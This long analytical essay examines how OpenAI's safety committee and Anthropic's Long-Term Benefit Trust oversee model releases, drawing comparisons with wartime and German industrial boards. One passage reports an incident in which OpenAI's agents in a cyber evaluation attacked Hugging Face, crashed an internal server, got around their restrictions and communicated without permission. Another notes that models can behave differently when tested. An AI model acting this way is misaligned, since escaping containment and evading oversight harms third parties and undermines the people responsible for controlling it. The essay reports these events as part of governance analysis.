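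Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit form. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

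Testimony in court is better evidence than a press statement because a witness can be punished for lying. But OpenAI had an interest in showing at that trial that the nonprofit still had real control. The quoted testimony also doesn't include the names of the models, the faults that caused the delays, or the length of the delays, which could have been three more days of testing or three more months.

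The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may accept that the committee can stop them, or the two delays may have done little harm to the business, or the committee may have made formal requests only when it already knew management would agree. The best test of the committee's power would be a long delay to a valuable model that the chief executive wanted to release, but no such case is public.

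The informal delays may reveal more about how the committee works than the formal ones. If a model waited because the committee had not received the data it wanted, the committee held up the launch without ordering a delay, as it could if it had a right of approval. Since the contract must follow the practice before the restructuring, this is some evidence that launches normally wait for the committee's review, although Kolter didn't say that they had to.

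GPT-6 Astra should have been an important case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release on 3 September 2026 as the first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. InternetUA gave Astra as an example of a model on which the committee has the final decision, but there seems to be no public report that the committee met, saw the evidence and cleared the model.

It would be very surprising if the committee hadn't reviewed Astra, given how dangerous OpenAI considered the model. The important question is how thorough the review was. Kolter and his colleagues might have spent a week questioning the testers, or had an hour's briefing from management the day before the launch. OpenAI could describe the review without helping attackers, for example by saying when the committee received the test results and whether it asked for changes.

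### What the committee knew in the summer of 2026

The committee's role is also unclear in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cyber evaluation. Not For Private Gain said it did not know whether the committee had played any role in the events before the attack or had been told about earlier failures to contain the agents.

OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, so managers could not have told the committee about the models' role during that week. But there had been earlier warnings. On 4 July, a week after staff had seen no need to stop the evaluation, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. If managers had told the committee on 5 July about the crash, the committee would have had two days to ask whether the evaluations were safe to restart.

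If the committee knew about the incident and agreed to carry on, it made a mistake or had poor information. If it didn't know, the fault is more likely in the rules about what managers must report and how quickly. These problems need different remedies, because a more expert committee might have made a better judgment, but only if someone had told it about the incident.

It is also possible that no reasonable reporting rule would have caught this. Servers crash all the time at OpenAI, and a committee of part-time directors can't review every crash. But a rule could single out cases where agents get around their restrictions or communicate without permission, as they had been doing since May.

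OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident. This usefully gives the investigators someone other than the chief executive to report to. But they should also find out whether the committee itself asked for the right information beforehand, and its members may not want to pursue that. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation in August, but it was about how the agents behaved. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, InternetUA reported, and OpenAI had not answered a question from TechCrunch about his views.

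### The criticisms of September 2026

Not For Private Gain published its assessment at the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra. It accepted that the committee had used its powers and called this encouraging, but doubted that the committee had enough independence or resources to oversee OpenAI.

One problem is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Kolter was then the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board. The other three long-standing members of the four-person committee he chaired, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sat on both boards, so Kolter was the only member without a duty to the company's shareholders outside safety matters.

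Some directors also have business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They include David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY. Both men joined both boards in July 2026, and their banks buy OpenAI's services. D'Angelo's case matters more here because he was on the safety committee. His company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that gives users access to many AI models, and is a major customer of OpenAI. Delaying a new OpenAI model could leave Poe without a product its users want. This doesn't show that D'Angelo has ever voted with Poe in mind, but an independent director is supposed to have no ties that give people reason to wonder.

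Overlap between the two boards has some advantages. A director who sits on the company's board hears about its plans early and can raise safety concerns directly in board meetings, where Kolter can only observe. The mission-only rule also binds these directors when they deal with safety. But the same person may discuss revenue forecasts in one meeting and have to set them aside in a safety committee meeting later that day. OpenAI must give directors who serve on both boards annual training on their two sets of duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

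The criticism about time is that all the members are part-time. If five members each spent four hours a week on the committee, for example, they would have 20 hours in total, about half of one full-time job, to oversee a company that was running hundreds of agents in a single evaluation. Part-time members can still do useful work if they have full-time staff, as judges and members of parliament do.

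Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for its charitable work and general operations, and had no chief executive. When a lawyer in the Musk trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company does that research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he wasn't necessarily denying that the nonprofit oversees safety. But he chairs both boards, and he described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, even though the committee that can overrule it belongs to the nonprofit.

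Money can't be the reason for the lack of staff. In March the Foundation announced that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty experts at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $10 million, or 1 per cent of that. Under paragraph 13 of California's memorandum, the company must also provide the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

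So if Kolter lacks staff, the Foundation's directors can fix that without asking the company's permission. Borrowed employees would be less useful than the Foundation's own, since they would eventually return to jobs under the chief executive. A few people who work only for the committee could read raw test logs, talk to safety researchers and tell Kolter which questions to ask. In 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin later co-signed the September assessment.

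OpenAI does not seem to have answered the September criticisms one by one. It could point to Kolter's testimony, the committee's role in the Hugging Face investigation, and a new member it announced about a week later.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by early September 2026 and expected the first around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum doesn't require the report to mention the committee, so a compliant report might still leave out how often the committee had delayed a model.

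### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of the model's answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models.

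In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, but called the figures subjective and unstable. His main worry is that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research without people, and that each generation could then improve the next faster than anyone could make it safe.

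Much of the risk he describes comes from the whole industry, so halting one company's release would remove only part of it. His estimates therefore don't necessarily mean that he should vote to halt every powerful model. He thinks an acceptable level of risk requires coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, he wants developers to improve their safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about risk. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's committee doesn't yet meet that standard, since outsiders can verify very little of what it does.

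Christiano's public statement gives him some influence beyond his vote. If he resigned over a launch, OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss his resignation as a misunderstanding, because he explained his concerns on the day he joined. He also gives the committee a second expert in machine learning. If its membership has otherwise stayed the same, two of its five members now have no vote on the company's board, up from one of four. Under majority voting, Kolter and Christiano would still need one more member to halt a release.

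Christiano's government job also creates conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his role as a senior technical adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This appears to restrict his government work but not his vote on the committee. The recusal doesn't remove every conflict, because he may already have seen confidential test results from OpenAI's competitors, and his government colleagues will be testing models from a company whose safety he helps oversee. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation.

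Few people have the expertise to judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or a government that tests models. A rule excluding them would leave mostly directors who cannot check what they are told. Recusal is a reasonable compromise for a short period, but over several years it would be cleaner for him to give up one of the two roles.

His appointment also affects one of the conditions set by the two states. By 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, OpenAI needed a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, which would have ruled him out. But the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, as does Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic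 risks*. Christiano also wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board. The Foundation's version is more reliable.

That satisfies Delaware, which asked that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. California's wording is slightly different. Paragraph 14 requires that "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director at the deadline. If it means a director at the time of the agreement in October 2025, he doesn't, and one of the directors serving then should have left the company's board.

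The second reading is more convenient for OpenAI, and it serves the rule's apparent purpose equally well, which is to have directors who don't answer to the company's shareholders. A newcomer may serve that purpose better than somebody who has just spent a year on the company's board. Neither attorney general seems to have said publicly which reading is right. The Foundation said that the appointment built on its commitments to the two states, but did not claim that the appointment fulfilled this one.

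### A safety committee required by law

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was controlled by a nonprofit and wanted to restructure. They had no similar leverage over Meta or xAI. Fan and Nguyen proposed that states change their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

Fan and Nguyen's committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would track AI risks with help from experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the board, and require regular audits. The venture capital industry's trade association might keep a public list of suitable candidates. Fan and Nguyen accepted that this would be a cost for young companies but thought AI safety important enough to justify it.

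The proposal is modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed American companies. The comparison is useful but somewhat inexact. The federal regulation the proposal cites mainly makes companies disclose whether they have these committees and whether the members are independent. Most of the actual requirement comes from the stock exchanges, which can refuse to list a company that doesn't comply. Many AI startups aren't listed, so the exchanges can't require them to have such committees.

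Fan and Nguyen would also require more expertise than the accounting model, in which an audit committee ordinarily needs one financial expert and the other members can be generalists. If all three members of a safety committee had to be AI safety experts, neither Nakasone, who knows about cyberattacks, nor Seligman, who knows how companies hide things from their lawyers, would obviously qualify. Requiring only one or two experts would leave room for such people and be easier to satisfy, because few AI safety experts have no ties to a developer.

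A bigger weakness is that Fan and Nguyen don't give the committee the power to stop a release. It would review and recommend, much like OpenAI's first committee in May 2024, though without the chief executive as a member. The board could still launch against the committee's advice. Fan and Nguyen also don't specify who should chair the committee or whether the chair would get information directly from the safety team.

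The proposal could be fixed by requiring companies to get the committee's approval for the most dangerous models and to notify it of serious incidents. This would make the law more intrusive. Legislators would have to define which models and incidents count, and courts might have to decide whether a company asked for approval in time. But without these additions, the law could produce committees that meet four times a year and only receive presentations. Boeing's directors set up their safety committee voluntarily, after two crashes. A law could at least make AI companies set one up before an accident.

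The law would also do better to define the companies it covers by what they build, as California's law on frontier AI does. A law for "AI startups" would leave out Google and Meta, which train frontier models but are not startups. State corporate law is also limited because the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its board. If Delaware required a safety committee with real powers, a founder who disliked it could reincorporate the company elsewhere, as Musk did when he moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A federal law, or a state law that applied to any developer selling models in the state, would be harder to escape.

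## Trustees who choose the board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release but can't choose the people who run the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors, but they have no known right to stop a release.

### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 because it thought being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* pointed out that this legal form doesn't make directors answer to anyone except shareholders.

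An ordinary trust looks after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows, and its trustees serve a stated purpose instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The purpose therefore doesn't clearly require them to put safety ahead of profit.

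The trust gets its power from Class T stock, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The trust now elects and removes the directors in four of the board's seven seats. Parallax's blog post *The Trust* dates the trust's majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

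The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Under the 2023 terms, they serve for one year at a time. Anthropic says they own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time.

### The founders' votes

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it divided them into five classes.

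| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the votes on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote |

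General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote on these matters comes from a single Class F share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, so four people can settle any general vote. The founders' own stakes in the company are much smaller. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other six own roughly the same.

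The founders also have a lot of influence over the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the revised prospectus, lists Daniela Amodei as its chair. She is also Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, so separating the roles of chair and chief executive gives the board little independence. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, is the lead independent director, a post that companies often create when the chair is not independent.

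Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors to make nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power is meant to check the managers, but it also lets a manager help choose directors.

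The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the committee votes and has no other members, any disagreement is a tie. Neither man is an AI researcher, so they depend on others to interpret test results. It is unclear which of them chairs the committee, or whether it can do more than advise.

### Choosing the deciders and deciding

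Trustees who elect directors don't make the board's decisions themselves, and they are even further from management's. They are like voters, who can replace a government but don't vote on its bills.

In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion about the powers in the 2026 prospectus. To remove the CEO, the trust can only choose directors who might dismiss him. Kevin Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus sending release decisions to the board, and he didn't report one sending them to the trustees.

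The trustees see some of the evidence, but the procedure for sharing it doesn't give them a vote. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes how, under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the trust receive risk reports and the feedback behind them once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the reports. The feedback could be the more useful part, because it may include objections played down in the final report.

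The trustees also advise the board and management on important decisions about risk. Anthropic hasn't published any of this advice, so it is hard to know whether the advice has changed a decision.

### When the trustees disagree with the chief executive

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive approves a model for release in a week. Two of the seven directors, both chosen by the trust, read the risk report and conclude that the model is too dangerous. The trustees agree with them, but the other five directors support the launch.

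If the board votes, the objectors lose five to two. They need two more votes, and the quickest way to get them, perhaps within an afternoon, is for the trustees to persuade the other two directors the trust chose. TheWrap wrote that such directors "won't easily forget those who nominated them", but they are legally expected to use their own judgement and may think the trustees are wrong.

If persuasion fails, the trustees can remove the two directors. This may not take long, since the trust holds all the Class T stock and Delaware law generally lets stockholders act in writing, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. But removal alone doesn't stop the launch, because the objectors would still lose by three to two. The trustees also have to fill the empty seats. They must find two people willing to join the board of a company worth about $1.5 trillion during a public dispute,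 check them for conflicts of interest, and give them time to study the evidence, because a new director should not promise in advance to vote against the model.

All this would probably take several weeks even if the trustees hurried, and the model would have been on sale since the second Monday. The new majority could then withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't undo any harm the model had already done.

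The trustees might not get a majority on the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trustees couldn't fill that seat freely, and a supporter of the launch held it, they could give the objectors only three of the board's seven votes.

They would also have to rely largely on what others told them. The 2023 terms let the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable effort. The trustees also get advance notice of certain important board actions, but a launch that the chief executive approves by himself isn't a board action, so it might not trigger notice. In this example the trustees would have the risk report and would probably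 hear about its weaknesses from the two objectors. They could ask Anthropic's testers for a briefing, but they would have less than a week to find out whether the objectors were right.

The trust is better suited to slower disputes. In January 2027, for example, Anthropic will have to judge whether its security has improved enough to start its delayed pretraining run. If trustees had doubts in early December, they would have time to read the evidence, question the directors, and perhaps replace one or two of them. Trustees could also prepare for urgent disputes by keeping a short list of people ready to join the board and asking for risk reports before the chief executive approves them. The best preparation would be to choose only directors who would demand a vote before any dangerous launch. None of this requires new powers, although Anthropic would have to agree to send the reports earlier.

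The possibility of removal may also influence directors who are never removed. A director who knows that the trustees read risk reports closely has a reason to read them too. The strength of this effect depends on whether directors believe the trustees would act, and there seems to be no public case of the trust removing anyone.

### What the designers wanted

John Morley is a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman are partners at a law firm. All three advised Anthropic on the trust. That gave them a professional interest in defending it, but they also knew its terms better than almost anyone outside the company.

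The argument for the trust starts with the founders' belief that AI may soon be immensely powerful, while few laws or customs yet restrain the companies building it. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, so they needed investors' money as well as protection from investors' pressure. Giving the trust unlimited power might have frightened investors away, but the trust would have offered no protection if investors could abolish it at any time.

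The rules that Morley and colleagues describe are compromises between these two dangers. For example, the trustees choose their own successors but must first hear the chief executive's views. They serve one-year terms, so they regularly reassess each other. Stockholders can change the trust against the trustees' wishes, but only by a supermajority that grows larger over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and people learn how well the trust works. The lawyers called this power a failsafe and wrote that Anthropic regarded the arrangement as a modest experiment.

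When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, as he recalled in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to make money for shareholders, Anthropic's must consider shareholders' interests along with the public's. Anthropic's trustees also aren't on the board, so they can't dismiss a chief executive themselves.

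Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less certain. She told TheWrap that she could see such a crisis happening at Anthropic. Her answer has become more plausible since then, because the trust had only one of the five seats at the time and now has a majority. It isn't obvious that Anthropic should want to eliminate the risk, because if the trust's directors could never remove the chief executive against his will, they would have little bargaining power in a serious argument about safety.

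### The objections and the 2026 terms

An early objection was that the founders had helped choose the people who were supposed to check them. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Both seem right, since founders who care about safety may well pick trustees who also care about it, but may also pick people they get on with.

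This objection is weaker than it was. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, and Zach Robinson were among Anthropic's first trustees. Both have left, and other trustees chose their successors. But the company still has a say in every choice, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and works in global health, has been a trustee from the beginning. Letting an outside body, such as a university or a scientific academy, nominate one or two of the trustees would answer the objection better.

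One-year terms add to the problem. A trustee who irritates the company can lose her seat within months if her colleagues want to avoid conflict. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, by contrast, have 14-year terms. If the trustees served for four or five years, they would still have to seek reappointment, but they could make an unpopular decision without losing their seats soon afterward.

Another objection was that the trust was slow to use its powers. It could elect one director in 2023 but didn't do so until May 2024, when it chose the software executive Jay Kreps. Its appointees didn't hold a majority of the board until almost two years after that. Anthropic released several generations of models in the meantime. The trust was also short of trustees. Parallax listed only three in 2026: Shah, the national security think tank head Richard Fontaine, and the former judge Mariano-Florentino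 Cuéllar. Ben Bernanke then joined them, and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported the appointment of the physicist Christopher Stubbs on 21 October. That appears to have filled the last seat, so this objection is now much weaker, provided the trustees replace departing members faster in future.

The most serious objection is to the supermajority provision, whose meaning has changed. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees. Critics worried that Google and Amazon, which had invested billions, might assemble the necessary votes, or that an aggressive investor might buy enough shares to end the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell when the price rose. In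 June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a "kill switch" in investors' hands, in a report on a Harvard Law paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but not a solution to the conflict between mission and money.

The share classes of November 2026 make a hostile takeover of this kind much harder. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which generally don't vote. If the founders' votes count in a decision on the trust, no supermajority is possible without them, because everyone else together has only 49.9 per cent.

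But thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is correct, the power to override the trustees has passed largely from investors to the people the trustees are supposed to oversee. In the dispute over the dangerous model, a chief executive supported by three other founders could seek the remaining votes from his staff. Anthropic's staff might be able to reverse a board decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to do so in 2023.

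The design of the employees' shares makes this less worrying. According to thezvi, employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given away much of what they would gain from a launch. They may still believe in the model they have spent a year building, or want their chosen charities to receive more, but they are probably better judges of a safety dispute than investors who recently bought shares.

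The founders have no obvious financial reason to abolish the trust. They already control most general votes and have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. But they might sincerely think a cautious trust was wrong, and nobody else could stop them from abolishing it. A useful amendment would require the consent of at least one independent group, such as outside Class A shareholders voting separately, before the founders and employees could override the trustees.

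A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees, so its terms must give someone else that right. The 2023 terms gave it to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. Neither is likely to sue trustees for being too lax about safety, and stockholders would more naturally sue over a decision that cost them money. Anthropic could fix this by giving the right to an outside safety organisation or, as OpenAI has done, to a state attorney general. It is unclear whether the 2026 terms changed who can sue.

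### Ben Bernanke and the kind of person who suits the office

Bernanke is an economist who won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, a term that included the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Anthropic explained his appointment mainly by his knowledge of the economy, and expects him to help with its research on how AI affects jobs. That work is valuable but has little to do with overseeing safety, and a company can hire an economist to advise it without giving him a share in choosing its board.

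Bernanke's experience of running an institution in a crisis is a better reason for appointing him. In 2008 he had to make large decisions quickly with poor information, while banks had strong motives to hide their losses. Trustees in a dispute over a dangerous model would face similar conditions. He is also famous enough that his resignation would be front-page news, and he doesn't need a career at Anthropic. Shah gave similar reasons when he praised Bernanke's independence and judgement.

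Bernanke's weakness as a trustee is that he isn't an expert in AI. This matters less for a trustee than for the chair of a safety committee, because a trustee mostly judges people. But he has to judge whether a candidate for the board will ask awkward questions and whether a director has stopped asking them, and he can't do this well if he can't tell a good question from a bad one. The trust's design calls for expertise in AI safety as well as in national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was clearly an expert in AI safety, but none of the five people who appear to be trustees now is known mainly for work on it. thezvi complained that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

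Stubbs may help somewhat. He belonged to a team that used measurements of faint exploding stars to discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, after ruling out other explanations. An experimental physicist is used to asking whether an instrument really measures what its makers claim, and safety tests badly need that scrutiny. But he would still have to learn how a model can behave differently when it detects a test. The obvious solution is to reserve one or two of the five seats for people who already know this. Filling all five with AI researchers would be worse, since few of them would have chosen a company director before or dealt with a determined chief executive.

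Availability also matters, because a trustee who reads every risk report and meets the safety staff would be more useful than a more distinguished one who attends four meetings a year. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic could reduce that risk by publishing how much time the trustees spend on the job.

### Doubts about unusual structures

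Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But parts of it do have precedents. The Scott Trust owns *The Guardian*, Reuters has a founders share that protects its independence, and foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein reviewed research on such foundation-owned companies. Most studies found that they did about as well financially as comparable ordinary companies, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. This surprises many corporate lawyers, who would expect managers to become lazy or wasteful when no shareholder can replace them. The evidence on whether these companies do less harm to society is thinner but also fairly positive. The findings give some support to Anthropic's design,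 since steady owners may allow managers to think further ahead. But a brewery doesn't have to launch a new product every few months to keep up with its rivals, and none of these studies measured what happens when one careless decision could kill thousands of people.

The same freedom from shareholders can protect bad decisions. Trustees who choose their own successors might become incompetent, favour their friends or misunderstand the mission, and nobody outside the group could easily replace them. The stockholders' failsafe at Anthropic was meant to address this, and any change that makes the trust harder to override also makes bad trustees harder to remove. Still, the trust's worst plausible mistake would be to install an overcautious board, which would lose Anthropic money and customers. A board that isn't cautious enough could be much worse for everybody else, so it seems right to accept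 some risk of stubborn trustees.

Competition limits what even excellent trustees can achieve. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued that ordinary companies can raise money more easily and can lure away engineers with higher pay or faster work. A cautious developer then has to become more like its rivals or fall behind them. Investors don't seem to have been put off Anthropic so far, since it had raised $141 billion by June 2026. But the company is now under pressure to justify what they paid. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that using AI to improve AI is central to its business, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Trustees who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the plan investors had just put money into.

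Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders, NDTV Profit reported. The trustees can also cite this warning if investors complain about a delayed model.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought the greatest risk might be that these structures reassure governments too much. A regulator who reads about a disinterested trust with a former head of the Federal Reserve might decide that Anthropic needs less watching. They considered whether governments could give developers with good structures lighter rules or preference in public contracts, but only if the structures demonstrably discourage dangerous risks. No one has yet demonstrated this for Anthropic's trust. Its majority was less than eight months old at the start of December 2026, and outsiders know of no launch that it changed.

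They also suggested letting a government appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority. Such a director would see problems early and could tell the regulator what the other directors had known. Trustees who choose each other have no duty to report this. But a government may want powerful AI for its own military and could appoint someone to speed the company up. If it appointed only one of seven directors, that person would have to persuade at least three others first.

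## What industrial boards show

The safety bodies of AI developers are only a few years old, and most of their decisions stay secret. The public record on older organisations is fuller because historians, courts and accident investigators have gone through their files.

### The War Industries Board

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the army, the navy and the Allies were competing for steel and other materials. The government created the War Industries Board that July to allocate them, but at first its chair could do little except persuade. TIME's *War Front* blamed the board's vague powers for breaking the health of its first chairman, Frank Scott, and for the resignation of its second, Daniel Willard.

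President Woodrow Wilson offered the job to the financier Bernard Baruch on 4 March 1918, on better terms. The chairman would have "the ultimate decision of all questions, except the determination of prices", and the other members would cooperate and advise (Wilson, 1918, *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*). On prices, Baruch had to follow the advice of a committee that included the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Tariff Commission. Wilson also wanted him to have constant information about every government contract, purchase and delivery, so that he didn't have to rely on what each department chose to tell him.

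The letter gave Baruch little legal power over industry. *Government Control over Prices* (Garrett, Lubin and Stewart, 1920), a history published by the government, found that the board's legal basis was more doubtful than that of any other war board. The board's authority rested mainly on a peacetime act that let its parent council investigate and make recommendations. Wilson made the board independent in May 1918 but gave it no new powers.

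The board had already lowered steel prices without a powerful chair. On 21 September 1917 it met 65 steel executives, and Elbert Gary of U.S. Steel asked by what authority it intended to fix their prices. Robert Lovett, for the board, replied that a lawyer of Gary's eminence didn't need him to explain that. Three days earlier, the board had agreed to take control of the steel plants if the industry wouldn't cooperate, and the executives could probably guess this. According to TIME, everybody smiled and started haggling. They agreed on $3.25 per hundred pounds for steel plates, which had sold for $9 in July. Garrett and colleagues noted that the real reduction was smaller, since the mills had already sold most of their steel under contract and few buyers had paid the July price.

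The letter mostly changed how the government settled its own disputes. If the army and the navy wanted the same factory, Baruch could decide without winning a vote. His board rated contracts, and manufacturers had to fill those rated AA before those rated A, as Rockoff describes in an economic history of the war. Over the whole war, the board granted about 95 per cent of the purchasing requests that departments submitted for clearance. Here too, the low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because the board could also change when and where a department got its goods.

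Baruch still had to bargain with large industries. In August 1918 carmakers agreed to limit their output for the last six months of the year to 25 per cent of their 1917 total, or about half the 1917 rate, according to the press report *Manufacturers Limit Output* (1918). In return, the board gave them preference for the materials they needed to use up their existing stock, but they had to hand any leftover steel to other plants. When one carmaker with plenty of stock refused to limit production, the board told him that the Navy would commandeer his coal, according to TIME. Baruch later boasted that he hadn't had to coerce a single industry, but this is true only if such threats don't count as coercion.

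1914-1918-online, a historical encyclopedia, points out that agencies other than Baruch's ran the railways, shipping, food and fuel, and calls his postwar reputation as an economic dictator a legend. Before Baruch took office, William McAdoo, who ran the railways, objected in *William G. McAdoo to Woodrow Wilson* that an outside committee setting transport priorities would in effect be operating the railways. A safety chair at an AI company could meet the same resistance from whoever allocates its computing power.

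The board also depended on the war. Garrett and colleagues thought the country's wartime spirit was usually enough to make companies comply, and the government's powers to seize goods and control transport backed it up. That spirit and those powers weakened when the fighting stopped in November 1918, and the board closed within weeks. Baruch had been chair for eight months, so Rockoff warned that only limited conclusions could be drawn.

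The case gives some support to letting one person decide when several departments want the same scarce resource and delay would hurt them all. An AI company might need such a person in an emergency, for example to move computing power from a product team to investigators. But Wilson's departments all wanted to win the war, while a safety team and a sales team may disagree about how much risk is worth taking. It is much less obvious that one person should settle that disagreement alone.

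Wilson's exception for prices may be more useful to an AI company. He didn't explain it in the letter, but Baruch's business contacts had the most money at stake in prices. An AI developer could similarly let its safety chair decide most questions alone but require a committee to decide on releases and waivers, where commercial pressure is greatest. It would have to watch for decisions that bypass the committee. Baruch's industry specialists, many of them executives on leave from the industries they supervised, often settled prices informally with companies, even though a separate committee was supposed to set them.

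### Germany's neutral member and second vote

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers and approves some major decisions. Under a system called codetermination, workers elect some of the supervisory board's members.

A 1951 law covers coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. In its standard form, the supervisory board has five members from the shareholders' side, five from the workers' side and one neutral member. The other ten nominate the neutral member, with at least three votes from each side, and the shareholders then formally elect the nominee. If the two sides can't agree, the law provides for mediation. The neutral member can break a tie between the two sides, but doesn't have to be the chair.

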